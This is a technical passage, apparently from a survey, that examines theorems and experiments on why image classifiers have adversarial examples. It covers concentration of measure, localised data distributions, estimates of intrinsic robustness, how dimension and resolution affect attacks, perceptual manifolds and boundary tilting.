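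Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the average distance to an error in 60 trained networks, covering three architectures, five amounts of training data and four random starts. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. The average distance was close to the limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, so on this task the error rate nearly determines how far away the errors are. The first network's error rate was below one in 10 million, for which the limit is at least 0.23, so its errors at 0.18 were somewhat closer than the theorem requires.

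One of the three architectures shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1 and z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. On a typical input, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the input towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

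When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on an unlimited supply of new points, every coefficient ended up in the right range and the adversarial examples disappeared. This experiment shows that the spheres result doesn't cover an optimal classifier, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as doing so.

### Images from a smooth generator

Many image generators turn a list of random Gaussian numbers into a picture. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that each image in the data is g(z), where g is such a generator and z consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. They also assume that g is smooth in the sense that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

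A classifier that labels images also divides the space of z into regions, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies there. The constant L converts distances between values of z into distances between images. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share that an attacker can relabel with a change of length η or less is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²))

At η = 2L, the bound is 83 percent. For two equally common labels, the more exact version of the theorem gives 95 percent. The bound is tightest when the classifier's boundary is flat in z-space, though that boundary may be strongly curved in image space.

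The altered image in this theorem is itself an output of the generator. An attacker who can also use other images may need a smaller change, but it will be at least half as large if the classifier gives every input the label of the closest generated image. Suppose a change of length r turns a generated image x into an input y with a different label. The generated image closest to y is at most r from y, because x is only r away. That closest image has the same label as y and is at most 2r from x, so the attacker could have used it instead.

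The theorem could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1 percent of generated images, and no label covers more than 49 percent, then for at least 81 percent of images a single change of length 2L or less fools both, even if their architectures differ.

The relative size of a change of 2L depends on the generator. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of z, which is at least √(d − 1). For L = 1 and d = 100, a change of 2L is about 20 percent of an image's length. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed a change of 0.19 percent. With L = 1, the theorem would guarantee changes that small only if z had about 1.1 million dimensions, seven times the number of values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

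### Product distributions and other concentrated spaces

The general theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* needs only an upper bound on the concentration function α. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for many spaces, including some where the slowest-growing sets are unknown. In a class of spaces called normal Lévy families, α falls so quickly that, for a fixed error rate, the required change relative to the typical size of an input shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This relative change still goes to zero if the error rate falls as n grows, as long as it falls more slowly than exponentially.

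Product distributions, in which every input value is independent of the others, are one example. Distance here is the number of values the attacker changes. If each input has n values and the error region S has probability μ(S), all but a share exp(−b²/n)/μ(S) of inputs lie within b changes of S. For an error rate of 1 percent, half of all inputs are therefore within 2.3√n changes of an error. That is 128 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized input (4.2 percent), or 893 of the values in an input with 150,528 (0.6 percent).

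This general result is weaker, because the distances it gives are larger than those from exact isoperimetric inequalities. Independence is also an unrealistic assumption for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

### Bounded densities on the cube

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume each class's density has a finite maximum, U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class confined to a fraction v of the volume has U of at least 1/v.

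Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a standard Gaussian point into a uniformly random point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. The Gaussian inequality therefore carries over to the cube. The inputs with other labels fill at least half of the volume, so expanding them by ε leaves out a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class can have at most U times that much probability there. So a random member of the class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

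1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The original paper prints −2πε² in the exponent of its ℓ2 formula, but its own derivation gives −πε², as in the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use.)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3 percent. In a CIFAR-10-sized image, a change of length 1 has a root-mean-square size of 4.6 brightness steps out of 255. But a class with U = 1 consists of random noise. If a class is spread evenly over a cube with half the side length, U is 2³⁰⁷². The formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 26.0. At ε = 26.1, the result exceeds 99 percent. A change that long has a root-mean-square size of nearly half the brightness range and would be plainly visible.

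The ℓ∞ version has the same formula but is much weaker in practice. For example, a classifier might compare the first of an image's 3,072 values with 0.5 and ignore the rest. On uniformly random images, the average distance to its boundary is 0.25 in both norms. That is tiny in the ℓ2 norm, where two random images are typically about 23 apart, but in the ℓ∞ norm it is a quarter of the brightness range. A theorem about all classifiers on the cube has to hold for this one too, so it can't guarantee that smaller ℓ∞ changes are enough on average.

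### Errors in noise and adversarial distance

All four theorems need an assumption about how the data are distributed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided that assumption by studying copies of a single image to which they had added Gaussian noise, so they knew the distribution.

If the boundary is flat and a share μ of noisy copies are errors, the nearest error is at distance

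−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the original image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, that is 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

For boundaries of any shape, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the median noisy copy is within this distance of an error, but it does not limit how far the original image is from one. For example, if the errors are all inputs more than 5.71 from the original, 1 percent of noisy copies are again errors. The median noisy copy is then only 0.17 from an error, while the original is 5.71 away. Whether ordinary images are close to errors therefore has to be measured.

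For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They tested five networks: one with ordinary training and one trained on Gaussian noise for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained one for CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most from it, with errors farther away than predicted. In all five networks, the distances from noisy copies to the nearest error found were close to the isoperimetric limit.

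For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, that rate would place it 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that label found it at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38 percent of noisy copies as indri.

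Training on strong Gaussian noise moved the nearest errors farther away, though less than adversarial training did. Networks trained this way still misclassified many noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9 percent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images. By the flat-boundary formula, keeping all errors at a distance of more than 5 from an ImageNet photograph would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ in noise with σ = 0.6.

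The link is useful for checking defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only made gradients uninformative, and none reduced errors in noise. Randomised smoothing, which labels an input by majority vote over noisy copies, relies on a similar relation between noise and distance. But the link can fail, as it did for an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but was less accurate in noise at σ = 0.3 (78.2 percent against 96.9 percent). The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which makes its boundary very different from a flat one.

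### Nearby errors can be visible or hard to find

The inevitability theorems prove that an error exists within some distance, but they don't give a way to find it. Shafahi and colleagues note that finding it can be computationally hard, for example because the classifier's output is locally flat, as it is around (0.6, 0.6) in the network with seven linear regions. A classifier can avoid the cube theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" on most of the cube, but an attacker can then push images into the "don't know" region.

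A guaranteed distance may also be too large to matter. Shafahi and colleagues show that if a class fills a small cube with sides of 0.043, or 11 brightness steps, some member of the class has an adversarial example within a distance of √n. But √n is the greatest possible distance between two images, such as an all-black image and an all-white one.

The theorems that cover perfect classifiers also apply to people, since the proofs don't depend on how the labels are produced. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if natural images came from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional z, small changes would fool people on any classification task. If people do resist such changes, natural images can't come from such a generator. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) also applies its bound to human vision. That bound covers all possible images and needs no assumption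 about the data, but nearly all possible images look like random noise, so we can conclude little from it about photographs.

Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to test how much of the observed closeness a theorem of this kind could explain. They constructed a hypothetical error region, a half-space along a direction in which the digits vary greatly. It contains 1 percent of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to it is 6.59. Any bound that holds for every classifier with a 1 percent error rate must therefore allow an average distance of at least 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7 percent error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer. The error rate and the distribution of the digits can't explain that difference, so it must come from where the network's errors lie.

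## How little space images occupy and how much each class is given

Shafahi and colleagues proved their theorem about the cube of possible images on the condition that no class is "excessively concentrated". For a class with maximum density U, the theorem guarantees that about 1 − U/145 of its images are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 1. If a class fills less than 1/145 of the cube, U is greater than 145, so the bound is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

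Real classes of images almost certainly fill less than that. A class that excludes just the top 0.2 percent of each pixel value's range, about half a brightness step, fills only 1/469 of a 3,072-dimensional cube, because small restrictions on thousands of values multiply. At this distance, the theorem covers only data close to random noise.

### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. Their answer uses localised distributions. A class is localised if some set S contains at least a share 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most

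C · exp(−an)

where n is the number of dimensions and a and C are positive constants. Pal and colleagues call such distributions "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues introduced the word "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which is a different property.

The necessary condition applies to data inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 that keep some distance from its surface. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can move them by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most exp(−εn) times that of the class's decision region. This is because an input is safe only if it lies at least ε deep inside the decision region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that removing an outer layer of thickness ε from any region inside the ball leaves at most (1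 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, which is less than exp(−εn).

This condition is much easier to meet than it sounds. The cube of CIFAR-10-sized images fits into a ball of radius 27.7, so a change of length 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.018 after rescaling. Robustness to such changes requires a class to fit into about 10⁻²⁴ of its decision region's volume. But shortening the sides of a cube in this space by 1.8 percent also leaves only about 10⁻²⁴ of its volume.

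Localisation isn't sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strongly localised data, for which two things hold for every class k:

- a set Sₖ contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class's probability
- at most a share γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets

For such data, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. It assigns label k to every input within ε of Sₖ but not within ε of any other class's set. An input in Sₖ that starts more than 2ε from the other sets is still more than ε from them after an attack, so its label doesn't change.

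If one class contains all dark images, with every value between 0.2 and 0.3, and another contains all light images, with every value between 0.7 and 0.8, each class fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the CIFAR-10 cube. The two classes are at least 0.4 × √3072, or about 22, apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a classifier can still label every image in them correctly after any change shorter than 11.

The proof of the sufficient condition uses only the gaps between the sets, not their volumes, so the separation between classes determines whether a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider strong localisation generally intractable to check for real images. The gap between the closest training images of two classes is easy to measure, but it can be very misleading in high dimensions. If two labels were randomly assigned to 50,000 images of uniform noise, even the closest pair with different labels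 would be about 20 apart, yet no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. Large gaps in a dataset are evidence of separate classes only if new images don't fall into them.

Pal and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that a robust classifier exists. It doesn't provide a way to train one, so it is compatible with proofs that finding robust classifiers can be computationally hard.

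### How concentrated real images are

Localisation makes the cube theorem uninformative, but it leaves some inevitability arguments intact. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it invalidates the assumptions of the concentration results. Suppose the dark images are spread evenly over their small cube, and a classifier gets 1 percent of them wrong. At least half of the dark images are then within 0.093 of an error, compared with 0.93 for images spread over the whole cube. Packing a class more tightly brings its members closer to any errors among them. For classifiers that make some errors, the inevitability argument depends on how fast an error region expands under the real distribution of images.

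Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a method to estimate this. They look for the set of images that gains the least probability when it expands:

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

Here μ is the distribution of images, α is the smallest error rate considered, and E_ε is the ε-expansion of a possible error region E. Under attack, all classifiers with an error rate of at least α misclassify at least a fraction h of inputs. Concentration of measure therefore limits their robust accuracy to 1 − h, the intrinsic robustness.

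Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, and there are too many possible error regions to try them all. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a sample of images in place of the distribution and search only among simple regions. For the ℓ∞ norm, each candidate region is everything outside a union of boxes, and for the ℓ2 norm it is a union of balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of boxes or balls grows slowly enough relative to the number of images. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, the results did not generalize well from training to test images.

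In the ℓ∞ search, the algorithm ranks images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, groups the most densely packed ones into clusters, and puts a box around each cluster. The leftover images in sparse areas become the error region. This keeps the error region away from dense clusters, which it would otherwise quickly cover as it expands.

The table compares the regions they found with the best robust networks of the time, in percent of test images.

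| Data and budget | Region found | Region after expansion | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35 | 8.28 | 1.20 | 10.70 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22 | 29.21 | 12.70 | 52.96 |

On MNIST in the ℓ∞ norm, the network's error rate was already close to the estimate. In the other two cases, the network made far more errors than concentration could explain. A better search could only lower the estimate, by finding regions that expand less, so apart from sampling error the true gaps are at least this wide.

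CIFAR-10 images are also much less concentrated than evenly spread data. If they filled the cube evenly, an error region containing 5.14 percent of them would grow to contain at least 34 percent when expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. For the real images, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew only to 5.83 percent.

The networks in the table date from 2018, and robust networks have improved since. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a 2023 network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 percent on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. It misclassifies about 28.9 percent of images under attack, slightly less than the 29.21 percent estimated in the last row, so that gap has closed. A gap may remain at lower ordinary error rates, where the limit is also lower. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that an error region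 containing 5.94 percent of test images expanded to only 18.13 percent.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead searched among half-spaces, the sets that expand most slowly under a Gaussian distribution. Zhang and Evans (2021) report in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that this gave more accurate estimates and strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise mentions that factors other than concentration may explain the gap.

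None of these searches uses the images' labels, which Zhang and Evans argue are essential for understanding the limits. A slowly expanding region might consist of images that every reasonable network gets right. Real errors may have to lie elsewhere, for example where two classes look alike, and regions there could expand much faster. The limit for networks that learn from labelled data could therefore be stricter than the estimates suggest.

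### The same pictures at different resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and comparing them with larger photographs changes the subject matter as well as the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes. They used three datasets:

- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes
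- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes
- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one

Localisation is measured by λ = −ln(volume)/n, where the volume is that of a box around all the images of a class and n is the number of dimensions. The box's sides lie along the class's principal components, the orthogonal directions in which the images vary most, next most, and so on. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the whole cube.

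| Dataset | Average λ, 32 × 32 pixels | Average λ, 96 × 96 pixels | Typical side, 32 × 32 | Typical side, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a higher-resolution photograph, so images barely vary along most of the added dimensions. The volume of a class therefore shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For VegSeed's average class, the cube theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only if the pixels could change by a root-mean-square amount of about half the brightness range at 32 by 32 pixels, and nearly the whole range at 96 by 96.

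The exact values of λ are less certain. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals, of which VegSeed had only 300 per class. They describe this as a numerical device and don't claim that the altered images represent the true distribution.

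A distribution also looks too narrow in some directions when the sample has barely more images than dimensions. For 30,000 independent points from any Gaussian distribution, this would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96 by 96 pixels and by 0.03 at 32 by 32. This bias could explain roughly a fifth of the increase for VegSeed and a quarter for Food-30. It may be larger in practice because the altered copies aren't independent, but it would have to be enormous for the cube theorem to be useful here.

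The boxes also don't measure whether classes are separate. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ for the whole VegSeed dataset is 2.31, so most of the localisation is common to all the classes.

### Attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 classifiers on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each dataset and resolution, they combined each of four architectures with either ordinary training or one of three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. They attacked each classifier with PGD and recorded the smallest successful change they found for each image. The table shows the change that was enough to fool the most robust classifier in each case on 90 percent of correctly labelled images. Brightness steps are root-mean-square values out of 255.

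| Dataset | Steps per value, 64 × 64 | Steps per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions, n, grows. This is true for the change per pixel value, which determines how visible an attack is. However, the total ℓ2 length of the change grew for the most robust classifiers on all three datasets, though more slowly than √n, the rate at which it would grow if the change per value stayed the same.

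These results don't establish what causes the trend. The cube theorem can't explain it, because the data violate the theorem's assumptions. Localisation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so it doesn't show that a robust classifier exists. The classes may be too close together, or robust classifiers may exist that the networks fail to learn.

The trend seems to come from the networks, since the extra dimensions of a larger image evidently don't force a classifier to become more vulnerable. It can ignore the fine detail. For example, one could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels in a 256 by 256 image and pass the result to the robust 64 by 64 classifier. Averaging can't increase the mean squared size of a change, so the combined classifier should tolerate nearly the same change per pixel value as the small one. On VegSeed, that is about three times the change that defeated the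 best classifier trained at 256 by 256. The combination would probably lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and it would need testing because the original resizing wasn't exactly a block average.

Adversarial training may also have contributed. Its attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If that size is an ℓ2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, the total change to a training image could be at most 2. That is 4.6 brightness levels per value at 64 by 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400 by 400. But undefended networks also became more vulnerable, so this can't explain the whole trend.

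One of the architectures resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so CLIP's input size never changed. But on Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version fell by more than a factor of six as the images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. A 64 by 64 image has only 12,288 values, so an attacker who alters it can produce only some of the possible changes to the 150,528 values that CLIP receives. Higher resolution gives the attacker more freedom, much as a larger random subspace does.

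### Forcing a chosen label

The inevitability theorems mostly concern untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which must produce a particular one. If every decision region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, expanding the target region by about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to cover half of the cube, and the untargeted argument then takes over. For 15 regions of equal volume, this extra distance is 0.93, however many dimensions there are. Relative to a change that grows with √n, it eventually becomes negligible.

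In the experiments, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed a mean squared change 3.8 times as large as untargeted ones at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.3 times as large at 400 by 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, but rose slightly on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues interpret the general decline as agreeing with their theorem. But the extra ℓ2 distance that targeted attacks needed on VegSeed was 2.7 at the lowest resolution and 2.3 at the highest, well above 0.93. On Food-30 it grew from 1.7 to 3.2. Like the untargeted version, the theorem requires a bounded density, and real images don't satisfy that condition, so the agreement probably doesn't confirm the mechanism.

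### Noise that a network confidently calls a cat

A standard classifier has to label every point in the cube, including the vast majority that don't look like anything. Ten classes of photographs may fill almost none of the cube, but their decision regions together fill all of it. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to it with high confidence, usually a probability above 0.9:

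PM = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They draw samples from it as follows:

1. Start from uniform random noise.
2. Change the image in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the class's probability.
3. Reset any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds the threshold.

They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal components:

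(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and D if the variation is equal in all D directions. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of samples with r₂/r₁ above a value t is t⁻ᵈ, so we can estimate d from how quickly this share falls as t increases. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

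| Network and input size | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network samples | Neighbour estimate, photographs | Neighbour estimate, network samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 32 × 32 | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 | 10–11 | 2,650 | 21–23 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | 20 | over 130,000 | not estimated | not estimated |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 | 20 | over 135,000 | 45 | at least 3,450 |

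The samples from these networks look like noise to people. CLIP's set for a string of random letters has about the same estimated dimension as its set for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a perceptual manifold with 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions fills nearly all of image space, so any photograph must be close to it.

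### What the dimension estimates measure

Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold on CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions. A network's outputs are continuous, so every input above the threshold has a small ball of inputs around it that are also above the threshold. This is true however robust the network is.

The set of images that people call cats is also full-dimensional, because anyone who recognises a cat in a photograph still recognises it after imperceptible changes to the pixels in any direction. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's set with a collection of photographs, which is much smaller than the set of all images a person would accept as cats.

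The perceptual manifolds of the ten classes also can't each fill nearly all of the cube. No input can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so the manifolds don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube.

The estimates measure how widely the samples are spread, and the samples start as noise. For N samples of uniform noise in D dimensions, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for 224 by 224 images, almost exactly the figures for the standard WideResNet and ResNet-50. An attack on a non-robust network needs to change the noise so little that the samples keep their original spread.

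The results also depend on the threshold. CLIP typically gives an ordinary photograph and a matching caption a similarity of about 0.3, but Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, so the CLIP sets in the table exclude typical photographs of the things they are named after. Similarly, robust CIFAR-10 networks are only 60 to 70 percent confident on test images they label correctly, while standard ones are often at least 95 percent confident, so a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for the robust networks.

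Dividing all of a network's raw scores by the same constant greater than 1 leaves every label unchanged, so the decision boundary and robust accuracy stay the same too. But the network becomes less confident, so the set of inputs it classifies with confidence above 0.9 shrinks, and the search has to move farther from the noise to reach it.

### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues support the link between dimension and vulnerability with a simple model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D dimensions and choose its centre and a test point uniformly at random in the cube. The expected squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid is about

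(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each coordinate of the difference between the point and the centre has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into, nothing reduces this difference, which gives the first term. Within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers about R of that distance.

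In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension for their semi-axes, which were between 6 and 30, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) Even the full-dimensional distance is too far for the usual attack, whose ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared ℓ2 length of at most about 3.

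An open set always has the same dimension as the space around it (d = D), so in this model its vulnerability depends only on how far it extends, R, and not on its dimension in the strict sense. For example, a full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has an expected squared distance of 468, only slightly less than the 512 for a single point.

A large set needn't be close to the data, either. The classifier for dark and light images can compare the average pixel value with 0.5 and give each class half of the cube. If its confidence rises steeply at that boundary, a change of length well under 1 is enough to make it confidently label a typical noise image "dark" or "light". The participation ratio would be close to 3,060, as for the standard WideResNet, yet every real image is at least 11 from the boundary. So robustness doesn't logically require a low estimate, although it might for networks trained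 on photographs.

### Robust networks and the direction of cause

The evidence from real networks is correlational. Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Both dimension estimates fell as robust accuracy rose, even though nobody had trained the networks to lower them. The squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold also rose, from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. They found a similar pattern in ImageNet networks, using nine classes and a threshold of 0.8.

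The method itself partly produces the relation between dimension and distance from noise, because samples that have hardly moved must have nearly the same spread as the noise. Salvatore and colleagues did check that noise is a reasonable stand-in for photographs. Across their networks, the distance from photographs of other classes to the set for "truck" closely tracked the distance from noise and was only slightly shorter.

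The relation with robust accuracy is more informative, but the causation could run in the opposite direction from the one proposed. A robust network's output changes little when its input changes slightly. If that also holds when the input is noise, the search has to make large changes to reach 90 percent confidence, and these changes give different samples more structure in common. Robustness would then cause the low dimension estimate. The lower confidence of robust networks could also lower the estimate.

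The samples also became more natural as robustness increased. Those from standard networks had roughly equal power at all spatial frequencies, as white noise does, while those from robust networks had relatively more power in large-scale patterns, as photographs do. The network with 71.07 percent robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, its lowest-dimensional classes, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The most robust networks still had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs, and the main directions of variation in their samples matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

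Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds are about as low-dimensional as sets of natural images. Testing this would take an intervention, such as training a network to reject noise without training it against small changes to photographs. If the estimated dimension of its manifolds fell but its robust accuracy stayed at zero, something other than the size of the regions assigned to noise would be putting the boundary so close to photographs.

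## Where the boundary runs relative to the data manifold

Training constrains a classifier only where there are examples, and photographs fill very little of the space of possible images. Researchers often model this by assuming that natural inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Under this assumption, training determines where the decision boundary crosses the manifold but puts few limits on where it runs outside, so the boundary could separate the classes perfectly and still pass very close to every image.

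The manifold's estimated dimension depends on the method used. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, looked for flat subspaces and found that 98 principal components account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95 percent. For MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153. A curved surface can fit the data with fewer dimensions, and the neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues used gives only about 20 for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs. The codimension, which is the input dimension minus the manifold's dimension, is therefore around 2,900 to 3,050 for CIFAR-10.

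### Changes along the manifold and off it

Close to a given image, a smooth manifold is nearly flat. A small change r therefore splits into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it:

‖r‖² = ‖r_on‖² + ‖r_off‖²

An on-manifold change turns a digit into another plausible digit, such as one with a thicker stroke, while an off-manifold change produces an image that would not occur in the data, such as a digit with faint grey specks in the corners.

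Almost any change to an image is mostly off-manifold. If the manifold has k dimensions and the input space has n, a random change has only about √(k/n) of its length along the manifold, or 8 percent for k = 20 and n = 3,072. Even an attack unrelated to the manifold would leave it at nearly a right angle, yet several papers present such angles as evidence that networks are especially vulnerable off the manifold.

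### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to boundaries that tilt towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose each input has two values, and the second is always 0. One class lies around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0), so the data manifold is the horizontal axis. A linear classifier uses the score

f(x) = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

where θ is the angle by which the boundary tilts away from the vertical. On the data, the score is x₁ cos θ, which has the same sign as x₁ for every θ below 90 degrees. Accuracy is therefore the same at every angle, but the boundary distance is |x₁| cos θ.

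| Tilt θ | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 60° | 0.5 | (0.75, −0.43) |
| 84.3° | 0.10 | (0.99, −0.10) |
| 89.4° | 0.01 | (0.9999, −0.01) |

In every row, the boundary is a distance of 1 away along the manifold. When the boundary is strongly tilted, the shortest change that crosses it barely moves the input towards the other class.

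Tanay and Griffin derive the same relation in any number of dimensions. If the boundary passes midway between the two class means, its distance from each mean is half the distance between them, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the means.

Tilting the boundary lowers accuracy if the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt, but often very little. For Gaussian data whose standard deviation in that direction is a thousandth of the standard deviation across the boundary, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2 percent of labels but reduces a typical input's distance to the boundary by 84 percent.

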